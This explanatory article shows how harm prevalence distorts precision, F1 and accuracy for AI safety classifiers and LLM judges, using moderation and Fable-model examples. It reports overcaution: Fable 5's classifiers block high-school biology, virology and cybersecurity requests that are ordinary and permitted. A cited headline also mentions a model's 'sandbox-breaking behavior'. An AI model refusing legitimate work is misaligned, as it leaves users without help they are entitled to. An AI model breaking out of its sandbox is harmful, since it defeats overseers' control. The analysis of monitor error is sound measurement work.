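# Choosing metrics for safety classifiers when harm prevalence differs between populations

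## What a safety classifier is and how prevalence enters its scores

A safety classifier, or safety filter, scores messages, conversations or accounts for a defined harm, such as threats, fraud or instructions for self-harm, and flags those whose score reaches a threshold. Companies that run chatbots, social networks and messaging services use these classifiers to decide what to block, what to send to a human moderator and which accounts to examine more closely. Their traffic comes from many populations, split by country, language, age or product. The share of traffic that is truly harmful, called the prevalence or base rate and written π, varies between these populations.

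Several of the most common performance measures depend on prevalence as well as on the filter, which makes it hard to compare how well a filter works for different groups of users. A filter with the same error rates in two groups can look excellent where harm is common and close to useless where harm is rare. Medical researchers encountered this problem decades ago with screening tests, and much of the vocabulary comes from their field.

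### From score to flag

OpenAI's free moderation service has the usual parts of a safety classifier. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the model takes text or images and returns a score for each of 13 categories of harm, a yes-or-no flag for each category, and one overall flag. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a higher score means more confidence that the content belongs in the category. In one example from the documentation, a frame from a war film gets a violence score above 0.8.

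What happens next is up to the developer who uses the service. OpenAI suggests filtering the content, sending it for review, or intervening with accounts that keep submitting flagged material, and it advises developers to treat scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block. Developers can take the built-in flags or set their own cutoffs on the scores. (A score of 0.8 is not automatically an 80% chance of harm. Whether anyone may read it that way is a matter of calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies.)

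A lower threshold flags more harmful items but also more benign ones. Once the threshold is fixed, the classifier gives a positive or negative result, like a medical test, and every item falls into one of four groups: harmful and flagged, harmful and missed, benign and flagged, or benign and passed. When a benign item is flagged, the mistake is often understandable. *SITO* (2026), an audit of a commercial text-safety service in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk (a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian), gives the examples of a bank's own fraud warning, a victim describing a scam that is already over, and friends joking about a bet.

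### One filter, two groups

Suppose the same filter screens 100,000 messages from each of two groups. In both groups, it flags 90% of the harmful messages and 1% of the benign ones, but 5% of messages are harmful in group A and 0.1% in group B.

| | Harmful | Benign | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A: flagged | 4,500 | 950 | 5,450 |
| Group A: not flagged | 500 | 94,050 | 94,550 |
| Group A: total | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |
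| Group B: flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Group B: not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Group B: total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Sensitivity (also called recall or the true positive rate) is the share of harmful items that the filter flags. The filter flags 4,500 of 5,000 harmful items in group A and 90 of 100 in group B, so its sensitivity is 0.90 in both. The false positive rate is the share of benign items that the filter flags, here 0.01. Specificity is one minus the false positive rate, here 0.99. All three measures condition on the true label. Each is calculated from one column of the table, harmful or benign, so the size of the other column doesn't affect it.

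Precision, called positive predictive value in medicine, is the share of flagged items that are truly harmful. Flagged items can come from both the harmful and harmless groups, so precision depends heavily on the relative size of those groups. *The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve*, a methods paper on diagnostic tests, assigns measures conditioned on the true label to people assessing a technology or setting health policy, and predictive values to clinicians and patients interpreting a particular result. A moderator reviewing flagged items is in the same position as the clinician.

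The remaining measures mix rows and columns. Accuracy is the share of all items that the filter gets right, flagged or not. The flag rate is the share of all items that it flags, rightly or wrongly. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

| Measure | What it conditions on | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | truth (harmful items) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
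| False positive rate | truth (benign items) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Precision | the flag | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| F1 | both | 0.86 | 0.15 |
| Accuracy | neither (all items) | 0.986 | 0.990 |
| Flag rate | neither (all items) | 0.055 | 0.011 |

The filter is as likely to flag a harmful message in group A as in group B, and the same is true of a benign message. But about five in six flags are correct in group A, compared with about one in twelve in group B. The number of false flags is similar (950 in A and 999 in B) because almost all messages in both groups are benign, while the number of true flags drops from 4,500 to 90 because group B has far fewer harmful messages. This lowers precision and therefore F1, which makes F1 a poor metric for comparing groups.

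Accuracy, unlike F1, rises slightly when harmful messages are rarer. The filter correctly classifies 99% of benign messages and 90% of harmful ones, and overall accuracy is the average of those two rates, weighted by how common each kind of message is. It therefore approaches 99% as the share of harmful messages falls. An analyst who looked only at F1 would conclude that the filter fails group B, while one who looked only at accuracy would conclude that it serves group B slightly better.

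The flag rate is also a misleading measure of harm. Group A has fifty times as much harmful traffic as group B but only five times as many flags. In group B, the flag rate is nearly eleven times the true prevalence, so treating every flag as harmful would greatly overstate how much harmful material that group sends.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The link between precision and prevalence is Bayes' rule. Altman and Bland (1994), in *Diagnostic tests 2*, a short statistical note for doctors, give the formula for any prevalence. In the present notation it reads:

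precision = sensitivity × π / [sensitivity × π + false positive rate × (1 − π)]

The numerator is the share of all messages that are harmful and flagged. The second term of the denominator is the share that are benign and flagged. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that a flagged message is harmful, and the expression separates neatly into two factors:

precision / (1 − precision) = [π / (1 − π)] × [sensitivity / false positive rate]

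Posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The prior odds are the odds that a message is harmful before the filter runs, and they depend only on the population. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the filter is to flag a harmful message than a benign one. For this filter it is 0.90 / 0.01 = 90.

A flag multiplies the odds of harm by 90 in both groups, but the prior odds are much lower in group B, so precision is lower there too. In group A, the prior odds are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The posterior odds are therefore 90 to 19, which gives a precision of 90 / (90 + 19) = 0.83. In group B, the prior odds are 1 to 999, so the posterior odds are 90 to 999 and the precision is 90 / 1,089 = 0.08. Flags from this filter are more often right than wrong only where the prior odds exceed 1 to 90, which means a prevalence above roughly 1.1%.

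The odds form also shows that reducing false positives helps more here than raising sensitivity. Halving the false positive rate doubles the likelihood ratio, whereas raising sensitivity from 0.90 to 1.00 lifts it only from 90 to 100. *Diagnostic testing in psychiatry*, an introduction to Bayesian reasoning for clinicians, gives an example close to group B, in which 100,000 people are tested for a disease with a prevalence of 0.1%, using a test with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity. The test finds 99 of the 100 sick people, while the filter finds 90 of 100 harmful messages, but both produce 999 false alarms, and the test's precision is 0.09.

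Prevalence has the same effect in real tests. Altman and Bland use data on liver scans with a sensitivity of 0.895 and a specificity of 0.628, which give a likelihood ratio of only 2.41. Among the patients studied, 75% had abnormal livers, and 88% of abnormal scans were correct. Altman and Bland calculate that 45% of abnormal scans would be correct in a clinic where 25% of patients had the abnormality. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026) includes an example with a larger difference, taken from Germany's public health institute, about rapid coronavirus tests. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%, a positive result was right 2.0% of the time when 5 people in 10,000 had the infection, and 81.6% when 1,000 in 10,000 did.

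When harm is rarer, an unflagged item is less likely to be harmful. The corresponding multiplier for unflagged items is the negative likelihood ratio, which is the share of harmful items missed divided by the share of benign items passed. For this filter, it is about 0.10. About 1 in 190 unflagged messages is harmful in group A, compared with about 1 in 9,900 in group B.

All of these calculations hold sensitivity and the false positive rate fixed while prevalence changes. That is the right way to isolate the effect of prevalence, but real error rates may not stay fixed. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) warns that in medical practice they often shift too.

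### How rare harm is in practice

Group B is a fairly mild example of low prevalence by the standards of chatbot traffic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.01% show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. In a footnote, the company explains that a detector with useful recall must tolerate some false positives, and compares this to testing for a disease that one person in 10,000 has, where even a very accurate test can pick out more healthy people than sick ones.

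At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, the example filter's posterior odds are 90 to 9,999, so it raises about 111 false flags for every true one, and its precision is under 1%. For half the flags to be right, the likelihood ratio would have to be about 10,000. If sensitivity stayed at 0.90, the false positive rate would have to be about 9 in 100,000, over a hundred times lower than the 1% that seemed acceptable in group A.

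OpenAI cautions that when events are this rare, small differences in measurement can significantly change the estimates. At a prevalence of 0.01%, for instance, the filter in the running example would flag about 1% of all messages, a hundred times the true share.

Prevalence also depends on the unit counted. For psychosis and mania, the company estimates 0.01% of messages but 0.07% of users active in a given week. A filter that classifies whole accounts by the week would therefore have prior odds seven times as high as one that classifies single messages. With the same likelihood ratio of 90, its precision would be about 6% instead of 0.9%, though this comparison is only indicative because the account-level filter would have its own error rates. To interpret a precision figure, readers need to know whether the flagged unit was a message, a conversation or a person.

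Test sets tend to hide the effect of prevalence because their builders often include as many harmful items as benign ones. On a balanced set, the prior odds are 1, the posterior odds are 90, and the example filter's precision is 0.99. *SITO* warns that a false positive rate that looks small on a balanced set can leave moderators with mostly wrong flags. This problem has long been known in intrusion detection, the search for attacks on computer networks. The audited service's vendor says in its model card that it has not quantified the false positive rate on benign text. Without that rate, nobody can calculate the likelihood ratio or use it to predict precision for a new population.

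Research on predicting suicide and self-harm provides a real-world counterpart to groups A and B. In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 studies and criticised designs in which the researchers choose how many cases to include, often half the sample. Their tables include Bittar's 2019 British study, which matched patients who had self-harmed with controls so that 20% of the sample were cases. Its algorithm had a sensitivity of 63.0% and a specificity of 89.9%, and 61.0% of its positive predictions were right. The tables also include Bentley's 2025 American study, which followed 812,114 patients, of whom 0.4% went on to self-harm. Sensitivity (69.7%) and specificity (86.9%) were fairly similar to the British figures, but only 2.2% of positive predictions were right.

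Spittal and colleagues then applied a hypothetical algorithm with a likelihood ratio of 10, about the best their pooled results supported, to three populations. For suicide in the general population (prevalence 0.01% over a year), its positive predictions would be right 0.1% of the time. This rises to 17% for suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm (prevalence 2%) and 66% for repeated self-harm after such treatment (prevalence 16%). Safety filters can reach much higher likelihood ratios because recognising a harmful message is easier than forecasting what a person will do over the next year, but the same multiplication applies to both.

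### An old mistake among clinicians

*Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* (Meehl and Rosen, 1955) is an early account, from clinical psychology, of how base rates limit what a test can do. As *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* later summarized it, Meehl and Rosen noticed that their colleagues tended to confuse how often patients with a given diagnosis show a certain sign (sensitivity) with how often people who show the sign have the diagnosis (precision). Treating the two as equal ignores the base rate. Meehl and Rosen considered a test worth using only if it yields more correct decisions than the base rates would on their own.

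Doctors also did poorly on this kind of problem, as Science News reported in *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math*. The quiz, which dates from 1978 and which Harvard Medical School researchers later repeated with the same wording, described a disease with a prevalence of 1 in 1,000 and a test with a false positive rate of 5%. If the test catches every case, then among 1,000 people it flags one sick person and about 50 healthy ones, so a positive result means roughly a 2% chance of disease.

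Hefter and colleagues found the same confusion in 2026. They gave 30 hospital physicians and 56 psychology and medical students eight diagnostic problems that stated the prevalence, sensitivity and specificity, and asked for the probability of disease after a positive test. Depending on the problem, between 65% and 93% of participants answered incorrectly. The physicians did not score significantly better than the students, though specialists and senior physicians outscored residents. Participants also rated their confidence, and on average confident wrong answers outweighed confident right ones. The sample is small, with physicians from only two hospitals and students from one university's recruitment platform, but the result is consistent with a long record of similar findings. In an earlier study cited in the paper, 79% of 160 gynaecologists got a similar problem about breast cancer wrong.

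The researchers stated every problem in percentages because clinical information usually presents test results that way. Earlier experiments had found that people do considerably better with counts, such as 90 sick people among 1,089 positives. The benefit depends on how comfortable they are with numbers, and counts do not eliminate the error. A moderation team that reads "sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.99" can easily conclude that nearly every flag is right, whereas "Of 1,089 flags in group B, 90 were harmful" is much harder to misread that way.

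## Deciding what the comparison is for

Teams compare safety filters for different reasons, and the right metric depends on the reason. A company choosing between two vendors wants to know which filter works better on its own traffic. A company that already runs a filter may want to know whether it works equally well for two groups of users. After an update, the company wants to know whether the filter has changed or only the traffic has.

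If two filters screen the same messages from one group, prevalence is the same for both, so even precision is a fair measure. Prevalence can still determine which filter is better. In the earlier example, 5% of messages in group A and 0.1% in group B are harmful. Suppose the company considers replacing its filter, which flags 90% of harmful messages and 1% of benign ones, with one that flags 80% and 0.2%. Per 100,000 messages in group A, the old filter catches 500 more harmful messages than the new one and wrongly flags 760 more benign ones, or about 1.5 for each additional harmful message caught. In group B, it catches only 10 more harmful messages and wrongly flags 799 more benign ones, or about 80 for each additional harmful message caught. The company could sensibly keep the old filter for group A and use the new one for group B.

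Comparing one filter between two groups calls for sensitivity and the false positive rate, which do not move with prevalence, calculated separately for each group under the same labelling rules. (Whether both ought to be equal is partly a question about fairness.)

The cleanest way to find out whether a filter has changed is to run the old and new versions on the same labelled items. A rise in the flag rate on live traffic could come from a change in the filter, but also from more harmful messages, a different mix of users or a rewritten definition of harm. OpenAI warns that its estimates of distress among ChatGPT users may shift for reasons like these, and that future figures may not be directly comparable with past ones. A fixed test set goes out of date as users and attackers change how they write, so it needs fresh items from time to time, scored by both versions.

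| Question | Suitable metric | What to hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two filters is better for one group? | Sensitivity at the same false positive rate, or net benefit (true flags minus weighted false flags) | The items, drawn from that group's traffic |
| Does one filter work equally well for two groups? | Sensitivity and false positive rate, by group | Labelling rules, threshold and unit |
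| Has the filter changed? | Sensitivity and false positive rate of each version | The labelled test set |
| How much of reviewers' time will false flags take? | Precision and number of flags | The group's real prevalence |
| How many benign users will the filter disturb? | Share of benign users with at least one false flag | The period, with message volume stated |

### What a flag triggers

The choice also depends on what happens after a flag and on who is harmed by a mistake. OpenAI, for example, has expanded ChatGPT users' access to crisis hotlines. If a flag only brings up a hotline number, a false flag briefly irritates the user, while a miss could leave a suicidal person without help, so high sensitivity justifies many false flags. If a flag sends the conversation to a human moderator, precision matters much more, because each false flag takes staff time and exposes a private conversation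 to a stranger. If a flag triggers a block, a false flag harms the benign user, while a miss may harm people who have never used the product.

Some flags have almost no effect on the user. Constitutional Classifiers are filters that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built mainly to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the newer version, described in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a first stage that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier instead of refusing them. The first stage can therefore have a fairly high false positive rate, because users experience only the false positive rate of the whole system.

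In Anthropic's Claude Fable models, the effect of a flag falls somewhere between a block and a minor nuisance. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a flagged request in the company's apps normally falls back to a weaker model, Claude Opus. The user sees a notice, and the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. Developers using the API get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback, and requests that try to extract the model's reasoning get no fallback. The classifiers also check files, search results and stored memory, so text that the user never typed can trigger a flag.

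Anthropic charges for some blocked requests, including biology requests that its classifiers stop before any output. Anthropic says that charging for these deters coordinated attacks on the safeguards and that false positives are relatively rare in this category. A student whose harmless biology question triggers the filter may therefore pay for both the blocked request and the weaker model's answer.

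### Messages, sessions and people

OpenAI found signs of suicidal thoughts or intent in 0.05% of messages, and explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent among 0.15% of users active in a given week. The difference in unit doesn't fully explain the threefold gap, because the message figure also counts implicit indicators.

The estimates for emotional reliance on ChatGPT use the same definition for both units, and come to 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages. If the users concerned write as much as everyone else, about one in five of their messages shows signs of heightened attachment. (OpenAI notes that its categories overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice.)

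False flags accumulate as people keep writing. If a filter wrongly flags a share *f* of benign messages, and its errors are independent, the chance that a benign user who sends *n* messages gets at least one false flag is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

At a false positive rate of 0.1% per message, a benign user has a 2% chance of at least one false flag after sending 20 messages, 18% after 200 and 63% after 1,000. Two groups can therefore have the same false positive rate per message but very different shares of wrongly flagged users because one group writes more. To keep the share at 1% among people who send 200 messages, the filter could wrongly flag only about 1 benign message in 20,000.

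Precision can fall sharply in the same way. Suppose a filter for emotional reliance has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. If 0.03% of messages show signs of reliance, as OpenAI estimates, 100,000 messages would produce 27 true flags and about 100 false ones, a precision of 21%. Now suppose the company flags every account with at least one flagged message, and each user sends 200 messages. Among 100,000 users, 150 show signs of reliance. Even if the filter finds all of them, it also flags about 18,100 others, and precision falls to 0.8%.

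Assuming that errors are independent is convenient but probably inaccurate. At a false-flag rate of 0.1% per message, users who each send 200 messages get an average of 0.2 false flags, however the errors are distributed. If all the false flags fell on 2% of users, those users would get an average of ten each and everyone else would get none. Fewer people would have a reason to complain, but the product might be nearly useless to those who did. Real errors seem to cluster, since people return to the same subjects at work every day. The Decoder quotes a medical physicist who could not use Fable 5 because the word "nuclear" comes up so often in the job.

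### What Claude Fable 5's fallback rate measures

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that the model's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. The safeguards covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its outputs. Independent testers got higher figures. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the testing company Vals AI saw refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8% of its tasks, and evaluators running Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported refusals on about 35%.

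All of these figures can be right, because each averages over a different mix of requests. If 3% of sessions concerned biology and all of them fell back, along with 1% of the rest, the overall rate would be just under 4%. Any group that makes up less than 5% of sessions could have a fallback in every one without pushing the overall rate above 5% on its own. The scores from Vals AI have the same pattern. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's overall score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%.

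A pseudonymous author, seconds0, tested Fable 5 on academic multiple-choice questions from several subjects. It blocked 43 of 120 questions (36%), including all 15 on high-school biology and 11 of the 15 on virology, but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. The 36% depends on which subjects were chosen, and 15 questions per subject is a small sample, but the difference between high-school biology and mathematics is too large to be chance. Security researchers had similar complaints. SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti of IBM, who wrote that the model refused even to read a blog post if it had any connection to cybersecurity.

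The figure of under 5% is a flag rate, so it includes correct flags as well as false ones, as The Hacker News (2026) noted at launch. If harmful sessions are rare, the average false positive rate per session cannot be much above 5%. The figure does not show how far below 5% that rate is, or how high it is for biologists.

There is also the problem of what counts as a false positive. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

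- Prohibited uses, such as building ransomware, which the classifiers should always block.
- High-risk dual use, such as developing exploits or testing a client's defences by breaking in. Anthropic intends to block these too, although professionals do such work legitimately.
- Low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems. The classifiers let many of these requests through but block a large fraction as a safety margin.
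- Benign uses, such as debugging, where Anthropic regards any block as a probable false positive.

A security professional testing a client's network with permission can trigger a flag that is correct by the classifier's specification, even though no harm would have followed. An evaluator who labels requests by the user's intent will find a higher false positive rate than one who labels them by Anthropic's categories. Both can defend their choice, but they have to state it and use the same labels for every group.

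### One product name, several filters

Fable's filter has changed repeatedly. Anthropic suspended the model on June 12, 2026, after the US government imposed export controls on it, and restored it on July 1 with a new cybersecurity classifier. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says the new classifier blocked a recently reported bypass technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged benign coding and debugging requests more often. Tests from June therefore measured a different filter from the one deployed in July.

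The August update, by contrast, loosened the classifier. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because it feared misuse and did not want to delay the model for everyone else. It then retrained the classifier on rewritten rules that exempted more benign uses. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's testing. Health questions and ordinary biology lessons benefited most. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back, so a virologist may have noticed little difference.

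When fallbacks fall by 85%, false positives may fall by a different percentage. Suppose 10 of every 100 fallbacks before the update were correct, and the new classifier still catches those 10. Total fallbacks then drop from 100 to 15, and false ones drop by 94%, from 90 to 5. If the new classifier misses some requests that the old one correctly caught, part of the 85% cut comes from lost sensitivity. Anthropic says it verified that the classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content, but "generally" does not quantify any loss.

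News coverage sometimes blurs the same distinction. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users, while ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reported a 60% reduction in false positives. Axios also reported 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions. That matches the August figure and may well describe the same update, so multiplying the two reductions would be unwise.

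The published changes for Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, are again relative. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1 in early testing across three Anthropic products. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%, and Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If those two categories made up nearly all blocks, about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks must have been for cybersecurity, because only that mix gives an overall drop of 55%.

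None of this gives the share of sessions that now fall back, either overall or for security professionals or biologists. Anthropic still tells users on its help page to expect high fallback rates in cybersecurity, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) directs organisations in both fields to separate access programmes.

Anthropic's figures for its Constitutional Classifiers are closer to a false positive rate because they cover only harmless queries. The first generation raised the refusal rate on these queries by 0.38 percentage points. The second refused 0.05% of them during a month of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5. If errors were independent, someone who sent 200 harmless queries would have had about a 53% chance of at least one wrongful refusal under the first generation and about a 10% chance under the second.

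Fable 5's "under 5%" is a share of sessions, while the newer classifiers' 0.05% is a share of queries, so the apparent gap of up to a hundredfold is misleading. If a session contained 20 queries and errors were independent, a fallback in 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of queries, only about five times the newer classifiers' rate. Part of the remaining gap must come from correct flags, which only the Fable figure includes, and from Fable's much broader range of blocked subjects.

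## Why F1 and accuracy mislead across groups

*Selecting a classification performance measure* (Hand, Christen and Ziyad, 2024) cites a meta-analysis which found that about 97% of published results on classifiers were error rates, which are one minus accuracy. Several recent papers on safety filters use F1 instead. Both measures depend on prevalence, and using either implies a judgement about how many false flags are acceptable for each correct one.

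### How prevalence enters F1

Write T for sensitivity and F for the false positive rate. Of all items, a share πT is harmful and flagged, π(1 − T) is harmful and missed, and (1 − π)F is benign and flagged. F1 equals twice the true flags, divided by the sum of twice the true flags, the misses and the false flags. Therefore:

F1 = 2πT / [π(1 + T) + (1 − π)F]

Dividing top and bottom by π shows where prevalence does its work:

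F1 = 2T / [1 + T + F × (1 − π)/π]

The F1 formula multiplies the false positive rate by the odds against harm, which are 19 in group A and 999 in group B. The example filter's 1% false positive rate therefore adds 0.19 to the denominator in group A and 9.99 in group B, so F1 is 0.86 in group A and 0.15 in group B. To reach 0.86 in group B with the same sensitivity, the filter would need a false positive rate of about 0.019%, less than a fiftieth of its current rate. When harm is very rare, F1 is roughly twice the prevalence times the likelihood ratio, so halving the prevalence nearly halves the score.

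A second filter is worse on both measures, with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a false positive rate of 0.02. Its F1 in group A is 0.67. If a company ran this filter in group A and the better one in group B, where the better one's F1 is 0.15, a report with only F1 scores would make the worse filter look better.

| Measure | Better filter, group A | Better filter, group B | Worse filter, group A |
|---|---|---|---|
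| F1 | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy | 0.986 | 0.990 | 0.966 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.85 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.945 | 0.945 | 0.840 |

The baseline for F1 also changes with prevalence. A filter that flags everything has T = F = 1, which gives an F1 of 2π/(1 + π). That is 0.002 in group B and 0.095 in group A, but 0.67 on a test set that is half harmful and 0.89 on one that is 80% harmful. So a filter must distinguish harmful from harmless items to reach an F1 of 0.67 in group A, but can reach it on a balanced test set by flagging everything. On a set with only harmful items, F1 reduces to 2T/(1 + T), and false positives don't affect it.

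### What accuracy rewards

Accuracy is πT + (1 − π)(1 − F). A filter that flags nothing has an accuracy of 1 − π, which is 0.999 in group B, higher than the example filter's 0.990. A filter is more accurate than one that flags nothing only if its true flags outnumber its false ones. For the example filter, this requires a prevalence above about 1.1%.

By Meehl and Rosen's standard, the filter therefore isn't worth using in group B. But if a flag only brings up a hotline number, finding one harmful message is worth about 11 false flags. Accuracy gives a missed threat the same weight as a wrongly flagged joke, which few companies would agree with.

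Hand and colleagues describe an extreme case. Suppose that for every combination of recorded characteristics, between 45% and 49% of people are sick. Declaring everyone healthy then minimises the error rate but finds none of the sick people.

### Two judges and a proposed replacement

In *Balanced Accuracy*, a position paper mostly by Meta researchers, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue for replacing F1 and accuracy as the metrics for choosing a judge. A judge is a language model or human annotator that labels whether a language model's responses break a policy, and developers often use these labels to compare models' violation rates. To choose a judge, developers test the candidates on a "golden set" of responses whose correct labels they know. Violations are usually rare in such sets because they are expensive to collect.

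In the paper's first example, the golden set has 1,000 responses, of which 83 (8.3%) are violations. Judge 1 (the paper's Judge A) flags 63 of the 83 violations and 133 of the 917 acceptable responses. Judge 2 (the paper's Judge B) flags 47 violations and 69 acceptable responses. The table also includes the Matthews correlation, calculated from these counts, and the prevalence above which Judge 1 would score higher if both judges kept their error rates.

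| Measure | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 1 leads above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 | any prevalence |
| Matthews correlation | 0.427 | 0.423 | about 7% |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 | about 11.5% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.68 | 0.71 | about 15.5% |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 | about 27% |

Judge 2 would have a higher F1 than Judge 1 if 5% of the golden set were violations (0.38 to 0.34), but a lower one if 20% were (0.61 to 0.65). The developers could reverse the F1 ranking just by adding about 40 violations of the same kind to the set.

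Collot and colleagues consider Judge 1 the right choice, and their argument rests on Youden's J, which is T − F. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2, so the two always rank judges the same way. If a model's true violation rate is *x*, the rate that the judge measures is

*y* = T*x* + F(1 − *x*) = F + J*x*

Subtracting one model's measured rate from another's cancels F, so the measured difference is J times the true difference. For two models with true rates of 2% and 4%, Judge 1 would report about 15.7% and 17.0%, and Judge 2 about 8.5% and 9.5%. Both judges greatly overestimate the rates, but Judge 1 measures 61% of the true difference, while Judge 2 measures 49%.

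The paper supports this with a simulation of 100,000 scenarios, each with three judges and five models whose true violation rates lay between 1% and 50%. In each scenario, the researchers used every metric to pick a judge on a simulated golden set, then checked whether that judge ranked the most pairs of models correctly. Balanced accuracy picked the best judge 75.2% of the time, macro-F1 70.7%, accuracy 67.5% and F1 61.7%. The average loss in ranking accuracy was 0.033 with balanced accuracy and 0.094 with F1. When violations made up only 0.5% to 5% of the golden set, accuracy became the worst choice. Beyond 1,000 to 2,000 labels, adding more made little difference.

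The simulated judges are odd, though. Their sensitivities and false positive rates were drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, so half of them flag acceptable responses more often than violations. In seven scenarios out of eight, at least one of the three judges is worse than chance in this way. Such a judge can still get a high F1 by flagging nearly everything, which gives balanced accuracy an easy win. The gap is probably smaller between realistic candidates. (The paper also gives two different sets of sample sizes for the same results: 800 golden-set labels and 200 responses per model in the main text, but 2,000 of each in the appendix.)

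J also doesn't fully measure how well a judge can detect differences, because false flags add noise. If a judge flags a share *q* of responses, its power to detect a small difference depends on J divided by √[*q*(1 − *q*)]. When the true violation rate is around 3%, this ratio is about 1.66 for Judge 1 and 1.72 for Judge 2. Judge 2 would therefore need about 6% fewer responses to detect the same difference, despite its lower J. Above a violation rate of about 7%, Judge 1 would need fewer. The paper's case for J is therefore weaker when violations are rare, although the two judges are so close there that the choice hardly matters.

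A more serious threat, which Collot and colleagues acknowledge, is that a judge's error rates may differ between models, for example because it favours responses from a related model. If Judge 1's false positive rate were one percentage point higher for one of two models, this would affect the comparison as much as a real difference of about 1.6 points. A filter whose error rates differ between groups of users would distort comparisons of their harm rates in the same way.

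### Balanced accuracy in a deployed filter

Balanced accuracy doesn't change with prevalence, but that doesn't make it a good criterion for choosing a filter that blocks messages. If the two judges filtered live traffic at 8.3% prevalence, then of every 1,000 items, Judge 1 would catch 16 more harmful ones than Judge 2 and wrongly flag 64 more benign ones, or four extra false flags for each extra true one.

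Balanced accuracy sets how many false flags are acceptable for each true one, regardless of the harm done by a false flag or a miss. A true flag raises sensitivity by one over the number of harmful items, and a false flag lowers specificity by one over the number of benign items. Maximising their average therefore means accepting up to (1 − π)/π false flags for each true one, where π is the prevalence. This limit is about 11 in the golden set, 19 in group A, 999 in group B and 9,999 at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000. Equivalently, it means flagging every item whose probability of being harmful is at least equal to the prevalence.

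Judge 1 flags 14.5% of benign items. Per 100,000 messages in group B, it would produce about 76 true flags and 14,500 false ones, compared with 57 and 7,500 for Judge 2. Judge 1 would therefore catch 19 more harmful messages, with roughly 360 extra false flags for each. It still has the higher balanced accuracy, because 360 is less than 999, the number of benign messages per harmful one in group B. A moderation team would reject both judges.

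Collot and colleagues advise setting a judge's threshold where J is highest. This is reasonable for measuring differences in violation rates but poor advice for blocking users. They do warn that the judge with higher balanced accuracy may have lower precision, and that some safety teams will care most about sensitivity.

Two very different filters can also have the same balanced accuracy. A filter with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.01 has a balanced accuracy of 0.945, and so does one with 0.99 and 0.10. In group B, the second would catch 9 more harmful messages per 100,000 and wrongly flag about 9,000 more benign ones. Reporting sensitivity and false positive rate separately makes this difference visible.

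### The costs hidden in F1

F1 has its own trade-off between catching more harmful items and raising more false flags. It equals twice the number of true flags divided by the sum of all flags and all harmful items. Suppose a filter raises additional flags, and a share *p* of them are correct. Each one adds 2*p* to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so F1 rises only if *p* is greater than half the current F1. Judge 1 ranks below Judge 2 on F1 because only 20% of its 80 additional flags are correct, which is less than half of Judge 2's F1 (half is 24%).

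Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove the general result. If a classifier's scores are calibrated probabilities, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the maximum F1. The best achievable F1 thus sets the number of false flags that the filter accepts, at the margin, for each true one:

false flags accepted per true flag = 2/F1 − 1

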